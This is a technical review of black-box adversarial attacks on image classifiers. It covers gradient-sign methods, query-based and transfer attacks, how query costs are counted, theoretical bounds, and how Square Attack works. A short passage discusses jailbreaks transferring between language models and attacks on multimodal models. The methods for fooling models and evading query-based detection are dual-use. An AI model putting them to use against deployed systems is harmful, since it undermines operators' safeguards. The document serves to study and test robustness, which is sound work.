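# Efficient black-box adversarial attacks: speed, transfer between models, query cost and localised changes

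## What black-box attacks are and how their cost is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong where a person would still get it right. In a black-box attack, the attacker does this without access to the weights of the model under attack, which is called the victim model. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which give a picture one label from a fixed set and often return a confidence score for every label. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a human, but a neural network labels one of them a yield sign.

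Models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than noisy images, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*). The attacker therefore needs information about which changes matter to the victim model, and this takes effort to obtain without the model's weights. Researchers have reduced this effort by generating the examples faster, making them transfer better between models, sending fewer queries to the victim model, and confining the change to part of the image.

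### The attacker's problem

Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the model. The loss $L(f(x), y)$ is the number that training pushes down. For most classifiers it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The attacker pushes the same number up:

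$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $x'$ is the altered image and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. This is the untargeted form, in which the attack succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and minimises $L(f(x'), t)$ within the same budget.

Untargeted and targeted attacks differ considerably in difficulty and consequence. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 categories, many of them similar, and an untargeted attack can succeed there by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues found such errors uninteresting and aimed instead for the label the model considered least likely, which produces mistakes such as classifying a dog as an airplane.

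The subscript $p$ shows how the change is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) covers attacks under the three common measures. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The $L_0$ norm is the number of pixels (or of separate colour values) that change at all.

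An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon = 4/255$ lets every value rise or fall by up to four levels, so a value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. At 16/255, the range is 104 to 136. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If these are scaled to run from 0 to 1, shifting every value by four levels gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.016, an $L_2$ norm of about 6.1 and an $L_0$ count of all 50,176 pixels. Turning a single black pixel white gives an $L_\infty$ norm of 1, the maximum, but an $L_2$ norm of only 1.7 and an $L_0$ count of one pixel. Attacks confined to a patch or a few pixels would exceed any small $L_\infty$ budget, so their designers limit the area or the pixel count instead.

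All three norms are proxies for whether a person would notice the change. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at 16 levels because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all, and 16/255 has since become a usual setting. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, called the best measure of similarity an open question. The appropriate budget also depends on the dataset. Many early results use MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, or about 76 levels out of 255. A change that large would be obvious in a photograph, but an MNIST digit stays legible because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper.

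### The gradient sign method

An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image: one number per colour value, giving how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Back-propagation, the algorithm used in training, yields all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step attack. Write $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the change to the image. For a small change the loss is roughly linear:

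$$L(f(x + \eta), y) \approx L(f(x), y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$$

The $L_\infty$ budget lets each $\eta_i$ range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the sum is largest when each term is largest. That means $\eta_i = +\epsilon$ wherever $g_i$ is positive and $\eta_i = -\epsilon$ wherever it is negative:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For a targeted attack, the attacker instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of $L(f(x), t)$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both the targeted and untargeted forms.

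The derivation also explains why changes too small to see can be enough. The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $g_i$. If those absolute values average $m$ and the image has $n$ values, the rise is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the image while the change per pixel stays fixed. With 150,528 values and a budget of 4/255, the rise is about $2{,}360m$. Random noise of the same size produces positive and negative terms that cancel on average.

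The method is exact for logistic regression but only approximate for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the approximation still worked well enough. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits and a deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4%.

The linear approximation holds only near the starting image, so the obvious refinement is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this iterated form:

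$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_k), y))\}$$

The clipping function moves any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 255. The experiments used a step $\alpha$ of one level, with 5 steps for a budget of 4 levels and 20 steps for a budget of 16. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the one-step method halved the model's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets barely reduced it further until they passed 32 levels. The iterated methods fooled the model more often, with finer changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), proposed by Madry and colleagues, is the same procedure started from random points near the original image. Madry and colleagues used between 7 and 100 steps, according to *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023).

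### Levels of access

Both forms of the method need the gradient, and only an attacker with the weights can compute it on the victim model itself. This is called white-box access, and each lower level of access gives the attacker less to work with.

At the next level of access down, the attacker can send inputs and read the confidence scores, which is enough for a score-based attack. The attacker can no longer compute the gradient directly but can estimate it by querying the victim model on two copies of the image, one with a single colour value raised by a tiny amount $h$ and one with it lowered by $h$, and dividing the difference in the loss by $2h$. This takes two queries per colour value, so Chen and colleagues calculated that one full gradient for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels needs 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds each, that is about an hour and a half for a single step of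 an attack that may need hundreds of steps. Much of the later work on score-based attacks tries to reduce the number of queries, for example by measuring only some directions, or by trying random changes and keeping those that help.

When the victim model returns only its top label, the measurement fails altogether, since a tiny nudge almost never changes the label and the difference comes out as zero. Hard-label attacks turn the problem round. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, write it as

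$$\min_{x'} \; D(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ne y$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two images. The attacker begins with an input that the victim model already gets wrong, which may look nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while checking that the label stays wrong. Such an attack has its wrong answer from the start, and what the queries buy is a smaller change. It counts as a success once the change fits inside the perturbation budget.

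At the lowest level of access, which Chen and colleagues call "no-box", the attacker cannot query the victim model at all and must rely on a transfer-based attack. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and submits it to the victim in the hope that both models err on the same input. They often do, but success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of success on the victim. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed examples on the network ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. Iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.6% of images, and one-step FGSM fooled it on 49.2%. On another network, VGG-16, the one-step attack did better, with 54.6% against 36.5% for the iterated one. The published averages, 30.3% for one-step and 27.7% for iterated FGSM, understate this gap because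 they include the surrogate. Over the other twelve models and defences, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. Iteration evidently fits the change to peculiarities of the surrogate, which is why later transfer methods add momentum and other techniques.

An attacker with more access to the model can still use methods that need less, and many attacks combine the two. An attacker who sees only labels can use queries to train a surrogate, and one who sees scores can use a surrogate's gradient as a first guess at the direction in which to change the input.

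Between 2013 and 2017, attacks went from needing a model's weights to needing only its outputs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used the weights to search for the smallest Euclidean change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They searched with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, and found that networks with other architectures or other training data often misclassified the same altered images. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues used this transfer between models to attack a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, using only the labels it returned. They started by having it label 150 handwritten digits, trained a surrogate on the answers, and generated further digits to query by shifting the existing ones in the directions to which the surrogate was most sensitive. The hosted classifier then misclassified 84.24%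 of the adversarial digits that they computed on the surrogate. In 2017, Chen and colleagues introduced ZOO (for zeroth-order optimisation), an attack that needed no surrogate. It estimated gradients from scores, a batch of 128 colour values at a time, and they reported that it matched the success of a leading white-box attack but took longer to run.

### What an attack costs

Papers most often report the number of queries an attack makes. On a commercial service, each query may cost money and count against a quota. Computation per example is a separate measure, and its natural unit for gradient methods is the backward pass. FGSM needs one, while Wang and colleagues adopt the usual settings of 10 steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one. Training a surrogate model also takes data and computing time before the first attack begins.

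Some attacks spread their queries over many images and others need new queries for each one, and a single query count doesn't show which. Papernot and colleagues also attacked digit classifiers that they had trained through their own accounts at Amazon and Google. Against the Amazon model, a neural-network surrogate trained with 800 queries gave a misclassification rate of 87.44%, and one trained with 6,400 queries gave 96.78%. When they changed how they generated new digits and, in later rounds, queried the model on only a random sample of them, 2,000 queries gave a rate of 95.68%. They tested each surrogate on 10,000 digits, so 2,000 training queries come to a fifth of a query per digit. Someone who wants to alter only one image would still need all 2,000. A score-based attack that works directly on the victim model needs new queries for every image.

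More visible changes tend to fool the model more often. Papernot and colleagues also tried a method that changes some pixels by the full range of their values. When it altered about 7% of the pixels, the examples fooled the victim model 14.70% of the time on average over several surrogates. When it altered about 29%, the rate was 55.53%.

The risk of detection rises with the number of queries, because customers rarely send long runs of near-identical images. An attacker can spread the run over several accounts, and a stateful defence stores past queries to detect it. A purely transfer-based attack sends only the finished input, so the operator has no such run to look for.

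### Counting successes and queries

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within the stated limits. Wang and colleagues count an untargeted attack as successful whenever the victim model's label for the altered image differs from the correct one. An image the model already misclassifies therefore counts as a success even if the attack has no effect, unless the tester removes it beforehand. The Amazon model above had an accuracy of 92.17%, so it misclassified nearly 8% of the digits before anyone altered them.

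Average query counts are easier to distort, because the tester has to decide what to do with attacks that use up their query budget without succeeding. Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 100 images, allowing each attack 10,000 queries per image.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the attack succeeds | 90 | 60 |
| Average queries, successes only | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total queries, failures included | 190,000 | 424,000 |
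| Average queries, failures counted at the limit | 1,900 | 4,240 |
| Total queries per success | 2,111 | 7,067 |

If the tester leaves out failures, attack A appears to use two and a half times as many queries on average as attack B. Counting each failure at the query limit reverses the result, with B using more than twice as many as A. B's first average is low because it excludes the 40 images on which B failed, which would have needed many queries. Lowering the query budget can also reduce this average, because slow successes become failures and are excluded.

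Counting failures at the limit also has a weakness, because the result depends on the limit chosen. If the budget rises to 20,000 queries and neither attack gains a success, the averages become 2,900 and 8,240. Zheng and colleagues report the success rate with the average and median number of queries, and expect a better attack to do better on all three. Even with failures counted at the limit, the median does not depend on the limit as long as fewer than half the images fail. When one attack has the higher success rate and the other uses fewer queries, the fairest comparison is a curve of the success rate against the number of queries allowed, which requires no choice about how to count failures.

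## What theory says about queries and transfer

A score-based attack estimates the victim model's gradient from queries, while a transfer-based attack uses a surrogate model's gradient. Either way, the resulting direction only partly agrees with the victim's true gradient. To a first approximation, the angle between the two determines how well the attack works.

### Measuring the gradient through queries

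Let $F(x)$ be the victim's loss on the image $x$, $g$ its gradient there and $d$ the number of colour values in the image. The two-query measurement of a slope, known as a finite difference, works in any direction $v$ of length 1, not just for a single colour value:

$$\frac{F(x + hv) - F(x)}{h} \approx g \cdot v$$

A one-sided estimate of all $d$ coordinates of the gradient takes $d + 1$ queries, because the query at $x$ is reused for every coordinate. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 150,529 queries.

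*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves that each estimated slope is off by at most $\beta h/2$, where $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point. A smaller step $h$ reduces this error, but if rounding or noise can shift each value of the loss by up to $e$, the slope can be off by a further $2e/h$, which grows as $h$ shrinks. The two bounds are equal at $h = 2\sqrt{e/\beta}$. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives bounds on the number of samples and the distance between them for noisy functions. It finds that smoothing methods, which sample random directions, may meet the conditions for progress only with a certain probability at each step.

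An attacker who cannot afford $d + 1$ queries can measure $q$ random directions, all at right angles to one another. Multiplying each direction by its slope and adding the results gives the part of the gradient that lies within those directions. Cheng and colleagues show that no other combination of the same measurements points closer to the true gradient. A full set of $d$ perpendicular directions would capture the gradient's entire squared length, or "energy", and by symmetry each random direction captures $1/d$ of it on average. If $\theta$ is the angle between the estimate and the gradient, then

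$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = \frac{q}{d}$$

With 1,000 directions, this is about 0.007.

The guaranteed rise in the loss depends on the square of the cosine because the loss curves. A longer step gains more from the slope but risks more from the curvature, and at the best step length the guaranteed rise is $\cos^2\theta\,\|g\|^2/2\beta$. Measuring 100 directions per step instead of 10 gives ten times the progress for about ten times the queries, so the bound on the total number of queries does not depend on $q$. The single-step guarantee requires only a smooth loss, but the convergence rates of Cheng and colleagues also assume a convex function, and the loss of a neural network is not convex.

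Attacks can still succeed with far fewer than $d$ queries, because the attacker rarely needs the best direction. Where the loss is nearly linear, a step has $\cos\theta$ times the effect of a white-box step of the same Euclidean length. With 1,000 directions the cosine is about 0.08, so the attacker needs a change about 12 times as long as the smallest change that would fool the model. If the $L_2$ budget allows a change of that length, 1,000 directions may be enough.

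Randomness also helps direct search attacks, which skip the gradient and keep any step that raises the loss. A fixed list of directions must include one that points reasonably uphill whatever the gradient is. That takes on the order of $d$ directions, and even the best may have a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the gradient. *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) reports that the best known bound for such lists grows with $d^2$, while random directions reduce it to $d$. Searching within random subspaces leaves it at $d$, which Royer calls "not enough for adversarial attacks".

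### Using what the attacker already knows

The ratio $q/d$ assumes that the attacker has no idea where the gradient points. Suppose the attacker already has a candidate direction, such as a surrogate's gradient or the estimate from the previous step, and its squared cosine with the true gradient is $D$. Cheng and colleagues show that measuring this direction together with $q$ random ones gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta] = D + \frac{q}{d-1}(1 - D)$$

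This is never less than $q/d$, so a useless candidate costs one extra query per step and does no other harm.

Knowing a subspace can help even more. Suppose half the gradient's energy lies in a known subspace of 3,072 dimensions. If the attacker draws all 1,000 directions from it, they capture 1,000/3,072 of that half, or about 16% of the total.

| What the attacker knows | Expected squared cosine with 1,000 random directions | Random directions needed for the same result without that knowledge |
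|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.007 | 1,000 |
| A direction with cosine 0.1 | 0.017 | about 2,500 |
| A direction with cosine 0.3 | 0.096 | about 14,500 |
| A 3,072-dimensional subspace holding half the energy | 0.163 | 24,500 |

A low-resolution attack uses such a subspace. It divides the image into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each 7 pixels wide, and changes all the pixels in a cell together, which leaves 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values to choose. This saves queries if the coarse grid holds more than 2% of the gradient's energy, since it has 2% of the dimensions. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels also has 3,072 values, but a randomly placed patch holds only 2% of the energy on average, so the attacker has to put it where the model is sensitive to save queries. Any subspace also caps the squared cosine at its share of the energy, so if it holds half the energy, no number of queries inside it will raise the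 squared cosine above 0.5.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect useful subspaces. The loss depends on the image only through the model's class scores, so its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of those scores. With 1,000 classes, the gradient therefore lies in a subspace of at most 1,000 of the image's 150,528 dimensions. The attacker doesn't know this subspace, which changes from image to image, so Liu and colleagues learn an approximation from a surrogate model's gradients.

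Their measurements instead test whether the perturbation, treated as a matrix of numbers, is close to low rank, meaning built from a few simple patterns. When they rebuilt perturbations from the largest 20% of these patterns, the median $L_2$ size rose only from 2.27 to 2.44. The proof doesn't imply that perturbations are close to low rank, because a gradient can lie in a small subspace and still look like an irregular picture.

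### What a label reveals

From a label, the attacker learns only which side of a decision boundary an image lies on. A label carries at most about 10 bits of information when there are 1,000 classes, and at most one bit near the boundary between two classes.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes a way to build a substitute score from labels. The attacker adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages how highly the target label ranks in the answers. If the model returns only one label, the average is the share of copies that receive the target label. An accurate average takes many queries. Suppose the true share is 50% for one image and 51% for a slightly shifted one. The attacker needs about 5,000 copies of each, or 10,000 queries in total, to reduce the standard error of the difference to one percentage point, which is still as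 large as the difference. If the model returned scores, two queries would give the slope. Hard-label attacks that stay close to the boundary use queries more efficiently. For attacks on language models, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that about a thousand queries were necessary when the attacker saw only the answer and about a hundred when the attacker also saw the scores behind each word.

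### Lower bounds on the number of queries

A known attack's query count doesn't rule out an attack that needs fewer queries. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, look for a minimum number of queries that every attack needs. They consider a two-class task and an attacker who sees only labels. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training set. After at most $q$ queries, the attacker must fix a rule for altering every future input, much as Papernot and colleagues did once they had trained their surrogate. In the basic definition, the attack succeeds if, with 99% probability over the training set, the rule causes at least half the errors that a white-box attacker could cause.

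The proof is a counting argument. Each answer is a yes or a no, so $q$ answers can form at most $2^q$ sequences, and the attacker can arrive at no more than $2^q$ different rules. Let $s$ be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers against which any single rule works. All the rules together then cover at most $2^q s$, which must reach 0.99:

$$q \ge \log_2\frac{0.99}{s}$$

If no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. The bound grows logarithmically, so it becomes large only when training could have produced an enormous variety of classifiers that need different rules.

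A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has this variety. Głuch and Urbanke place the two classes on parallel line segments and prove that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. (Here the attacker must reach a fixed share of the white-box errors, which need not be half.) The boundary in each place depends on the examples nearby, so finding it in one place helps little in finding it elsewhere. If the boundary is a straight line instead, the attacker can locate it with two binary searches, however many training examples there were.

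Their other example is a small neural network that separates two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions with a boundary shaped like an ellipsoid. They prove a lower bound on the number of queries proportional to $d$, but only for a simplified model in which all the errors lie in one cap of a sphere. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. An ellipsoid has on the order of $d^2$ parameters, so they expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough.

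For many learning algorithms, the bound also rises with accuracy, though slowly. For example, classifiers might err on one input in a million but have adversarial examples for half of all inputs. If every input, and every point within the attacker's reach, has the same one-in-a-million chance of being misclassified, the bound is 18 queries.

### The first-order effect of a borrowed gradient

Let $s_i$ now be the coordinates of a surrogate's gradient. The fast gradient sign method, computed on the surrogate, changes each colour value by $\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(s_i)$. To first order, the victim's loss changes by

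$$\epsilon \sum_i g_i\,\text{sign}(s_i) = \epsilon\left(\sum_{\text{signs agree}} |g_i| - \sum_{\text{signs differ}} |g_i|\right)$$

The same step computed on the victim would raise the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If the coordinates where the two models' gradients have matching signs account for a share $A$ of that sum, the step computed on the surrogate has $2A - 1$ times the white-box effect. When all coordinates carry equal weight and 60% agree in sign, the step has 20% of its white-box effect, because the 40% that disagree cancel two-thirds of the gain from those that agree.

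When only 60% of the signs agree, an attacker can compensate with a budget five times as large. On this approximation, a borrowed step at 16/255 does about as much as a white-box step at 3/255, which may be one reason transfer experiments use large budgets. Agreement of 60% is far better than chance. With 150,528 equally weighted coordinates, random signs typically produce an effect no larger than about 0.3% of the white-box effect, in either direction.

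Unequal weights can reverse the effect. If the 60% of coordinates that agree carry only 45% of the total weight, the effect is −10%, and the altered image slightly raises the victim model's confidence in the correct label.

For a step of fixed Euclidean length along the surrogate's gradient, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on defences, uses the squared cosine to measure how far models share adversarial directions. Squaring removes the sign, so two opposite gradients get a perfect score even though a step computed on one would lower the loss of the other. This is harmless in an attack that also uses queries, since one query shows whether to go forwards or backwards, but a purely transfer-based attack has no way to check.

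### Why the gradients of different models agree

The calculation shows how much agreement helps an attack but not what causes it. One explanation is that models trained on the same task learn the same predictive features, faint patterns that people ignore, so changing those patterns misleads every model that relies on them. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list this among ten theories of transfer in *RobustBlack*. They also report a result that a shared task alone cannot explain. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when the victim was an ImageNet model with a 2020 defence based on adversarial training.

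A supporter of the theory can reply that adversarial training teaches a model to ignore the faint patterns. If so, robust surrogates should work better against robust victims, and Djilani and colleagues found an average gain of 6.49 percentage points from using them. The experiments of Liu and colleagues are harder to explain with the theory. Their method remained effective when they used pictures of faces to learn a subspace for attacking a classifier of bird species. Faces and birds share no labels, so some of the common structure probably comes from edges, textures and other general features of images.

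A second account explains transfer by how closely the models' gradients align. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measures alignment as the average cosine between two models' gradients over a set of clean images. The calculation above shows that alignment is close to a restatement of transfer for one small step, and it leaves open why the gradients align. Alignment also describes only the starting point, which one-step and iterated attacks share, so it cannot by itself explain why iterated attacks transferred less well in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Robust models cause a further difficulty because their gradients are close to zero at most pixels, so *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* looks at whether an attacker can use a pixel at all instead of the exact size of its gradient.

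Some proofs assume the agreement between models. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) shows that one method of matching image features on surrogates moves the victim closer to the attacker's target than a simpler method does. The result covers a single step and assumes a certain separation between the models' gradients, which an attacker cannot check on a closed model.

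The third explanation is that an adversarial example transfers better from a broad plateau of the surrogate's loss than from a narrow peak, because a small difference between the models can put the victim's peak somewhere else. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) supports this with a bound that combines a measure of flatness around the example with the largest gap between the two models' losses nearby. The attacker can improve the flatness but can neither measure nor control the gap, and if the gap is large, the bound guarantees little. LGV draws its surrogates from the neighbourhood of a trained model, and its failure against the robust victim suggests that smoothing the surrogate's loss is not enough when the models differ this much.

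The original evidence for all these theories is also narrow. Djilani and colleagues' table shows that the tests behind the ten theories used only convolutional or simple feed-forward networks, and that the tests for five of the theories included no defended model. The test of gradient similarity used handwritten digits.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, ask why transfer sometimes fails. Adversarial changes to images transfer between classifiers, and text jailbreaks (prompts that make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse) transfer between language models, but two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between multimodal models. Gupta and colleagues propose that attacks on the input can transfer because models learn similar functions of their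 inputs, while attacks on a model's internal representation usually do not because each model arranges its representation differently.

Their proof uses two networks that compute the same function. The first turns the input into a list of $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second has internal numbers $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^T w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. Any change to the input has the same effect on both outputs, but a change $\delta$ to the internal numbers shifts the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first network, the ratio of the second shift to the first is the cosine of a random angle. This ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{H}$. With 512 internal numbers, the chance that the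 second output shifts at least 20% as much as the first, in either direction, is less than one in 10,000.

To test the idea, they trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in random seed. Changes to the images worked almost as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones. Changes to the internal layers were as successful on the attacked networks but rarely transferred. The occasional exceptions were at the first layer, where the networks' representations may not yet have diverged much.

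They found the same contrast in language models. Attacks on the internal representation of words mostly failed between independently developed models, but often transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model that they had fine-tuned to different degrees. The average cosine between representations was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models. Some independent pairs still scored 0.99 on another similarity measure, CKA. Rotating a representation leaves its CKA score unchanged, so a high score is no evidence that an attack will transfer.

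In the multimodal models they studied, an adapter converts image features into a form that the language model can process, and each model learns its own adapter. When they optimised the attack after the adapter, against the language model alone, it transferred, so they treat an image as closer to an internal representation than to an input. This goes well beyond the proof, because changing a pixel formally changes the input, and the proof assumes two networks that compute identical functions, which real multimodal models do not. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than rotations and that their study leaves out models that process images and text together from the start.

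### Real models and real products

Most of these results assume that the gradient changes gradually. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the gradient can jump wherever a unit switches on or off. Liu and colleagues note that these jumps make gradients fluctuate sharply over short distances. No finite $\beta$ exists at such a jump, so the error bound for finite differences fails.

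An attacker also cannot always take a small step. If colour values must be whole levels, the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255 of the range. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 image by one level up or down, in a random pattern, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.5. Over that distance, the loss may curve enough to make the measurement inaccurate.

The bounds also give rates of growth without the constants. A query count "on the order of $d$" could mean 1,500 queries or 15 million for the same image. The constants depend on the model's curvature and on how close the image lies to a boundary, and an outsider knows neither. A commercial service may also shrink the image before classifying it, round its scores or replace the model without notice. Głuch and Urbanke's minimum applies to an attacker who needs one rule for all inputs, while someone altering a single picture may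 need more or fewer queries.

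## Experiments where the model returns scores

In a typical test of score-based attacks, researchers download an open image classifier, choose about 1,000 images that it labels correctly, and run each attack on the same images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Square Attack, which does not estimate the gradient, has been the usual baseline for several years.

### How Square Attack works

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) builds on the observation that successful $L_\infty$ perturbations usually change nearly every colour value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down, so the attacker only has to choose a sign for each value. To measure progress, the attacker subtracts the highest score of any wrong label from the score of the correct label. When this margin falls below zero, the victim model misclassifies the image.

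1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe gets a random colour, made by moving its red, green and blue values up or down by $\epsilon$.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and gives it a single random colour change of the same kind, which replaces whatever change was there before.
3. One query returns the scores for the new image. If the margin has fallen, the attacker keeps the square, and otherwise discards it.
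4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the label is wrong or the budget runs out.

The first squares are 50 pixels wide and each cover 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. The area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and four more times after that, so the last squares are 3 pixels wide.

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much each choice contributes, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and $\epsilon = 0.05$, or about 13 levels out of 255. When they scattered the changed pixels at random and chose every sign independently, the attack took 401 queries on average. Grouping the same number of pixels into a square cut this to 153, and using one sign per colour channel within the square cut it to 73. The stripes matter mostly for easy images. Starting from random noise instead raised the average only to 91, but raised the median from 11 to 26.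 On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the images.

The argument for squares is based on how convolutional networks process an image. Their first layer slides small filters across it, and a change affects a filter most when the filter lies entirely inside the changed region. A 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 6 by 6 square in 16 positions. It fits inside a 3 by 12 rectangle, which has the same area, in only 10, and doesn't fit inside a 2 by 18 strip at all. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that squares are the best shape by this count. They also prove that a variant of the attack converges, but only for a smooth loss with no limit on the change. This is the slower variant, which took 153 queries.

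### Why random search displaced gradient estimation

The 2017 attack ZOO uses most of its queries to measure how a tiny change to a single colour value affects the target model's scores. These changes have almost no chance of fooling the model. In Square Attack, every query tests an image changed as much as the attack's limit allows, and the attack ends as soon as one of these images fools the model.

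Other attacks had already moved away from single coordinates. SimBA tries steps along a fixed set of perpendicular directions and keeps those that help. Bandits estimates the gradient from random directions, reuses the estimate from one step to the next and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. SignHunter searches for the signs of the gradient in blocks, starting with large blocks and moving to smaller ones. On Inception-v3 with $\epsilon = 0.05$, Bandits averaged 957 queries and failed on 3.4% of images, SignHunter averaged 471 and failed on 1.0%, and Square Attack averaged 197 and failed on 0.3%.

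The comparison is less clear under a Euclidean budget of 5, where SimBA averaged 651 queries on Inception-v3 and Square Attack 1,100. These averages exclude failures, and SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images, compared with 7.1% for Square Attack. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries reverses the order, with averages of about 3,970 for SimBA and 1,730 for Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead compared only the images on which SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, where SimBA needed 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

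Random search also works when the gradient is misleading. Some defences flatten or scramble the loss around each image without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. A network for MNIST digits that Madry and colleagues trained against $L_\infty$ changes has this property. Under a Euclidean budget of 2.5, its accuracy was 36.0% after white-box PGD with 100 restarts, but 2.4% after a single run of Square Attack. It was 32.4% after Bandits and 94.9% after SignHunter. AutoAttack, a standard suite for testing defences, therefore includes Square Attack alongside white-box methods.

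Djilani and colleagues warn that random search may be less efficient than gradient-based methods for targeted attacks, and that its performance varies considerably between architectures.

### Guiding the search with a surrogate

Square Attack starts with no information about where the victim model is sensitive. A surrogate model can provide some of this information, and researchers have tried several ways of using it.

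The simplest way to use a surrogate model is to take its gradient as a first guess at the victim's, as *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* did in 2019. However, a gradient only describes the loss near one image. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* that this is too little information and that such attacks still need many queries. They use the surrogate's whole loss function as the starting estimate of the victim's. Bayesian optimisation then combines that estimate with the scores received so far to choose the next image to send. *Black-Box Bayesian Adversarial Attack with Transferable Priors* also combines Bayesian optimisation with transfer, and searches a compressed representation with far fewer dimensions than the image.

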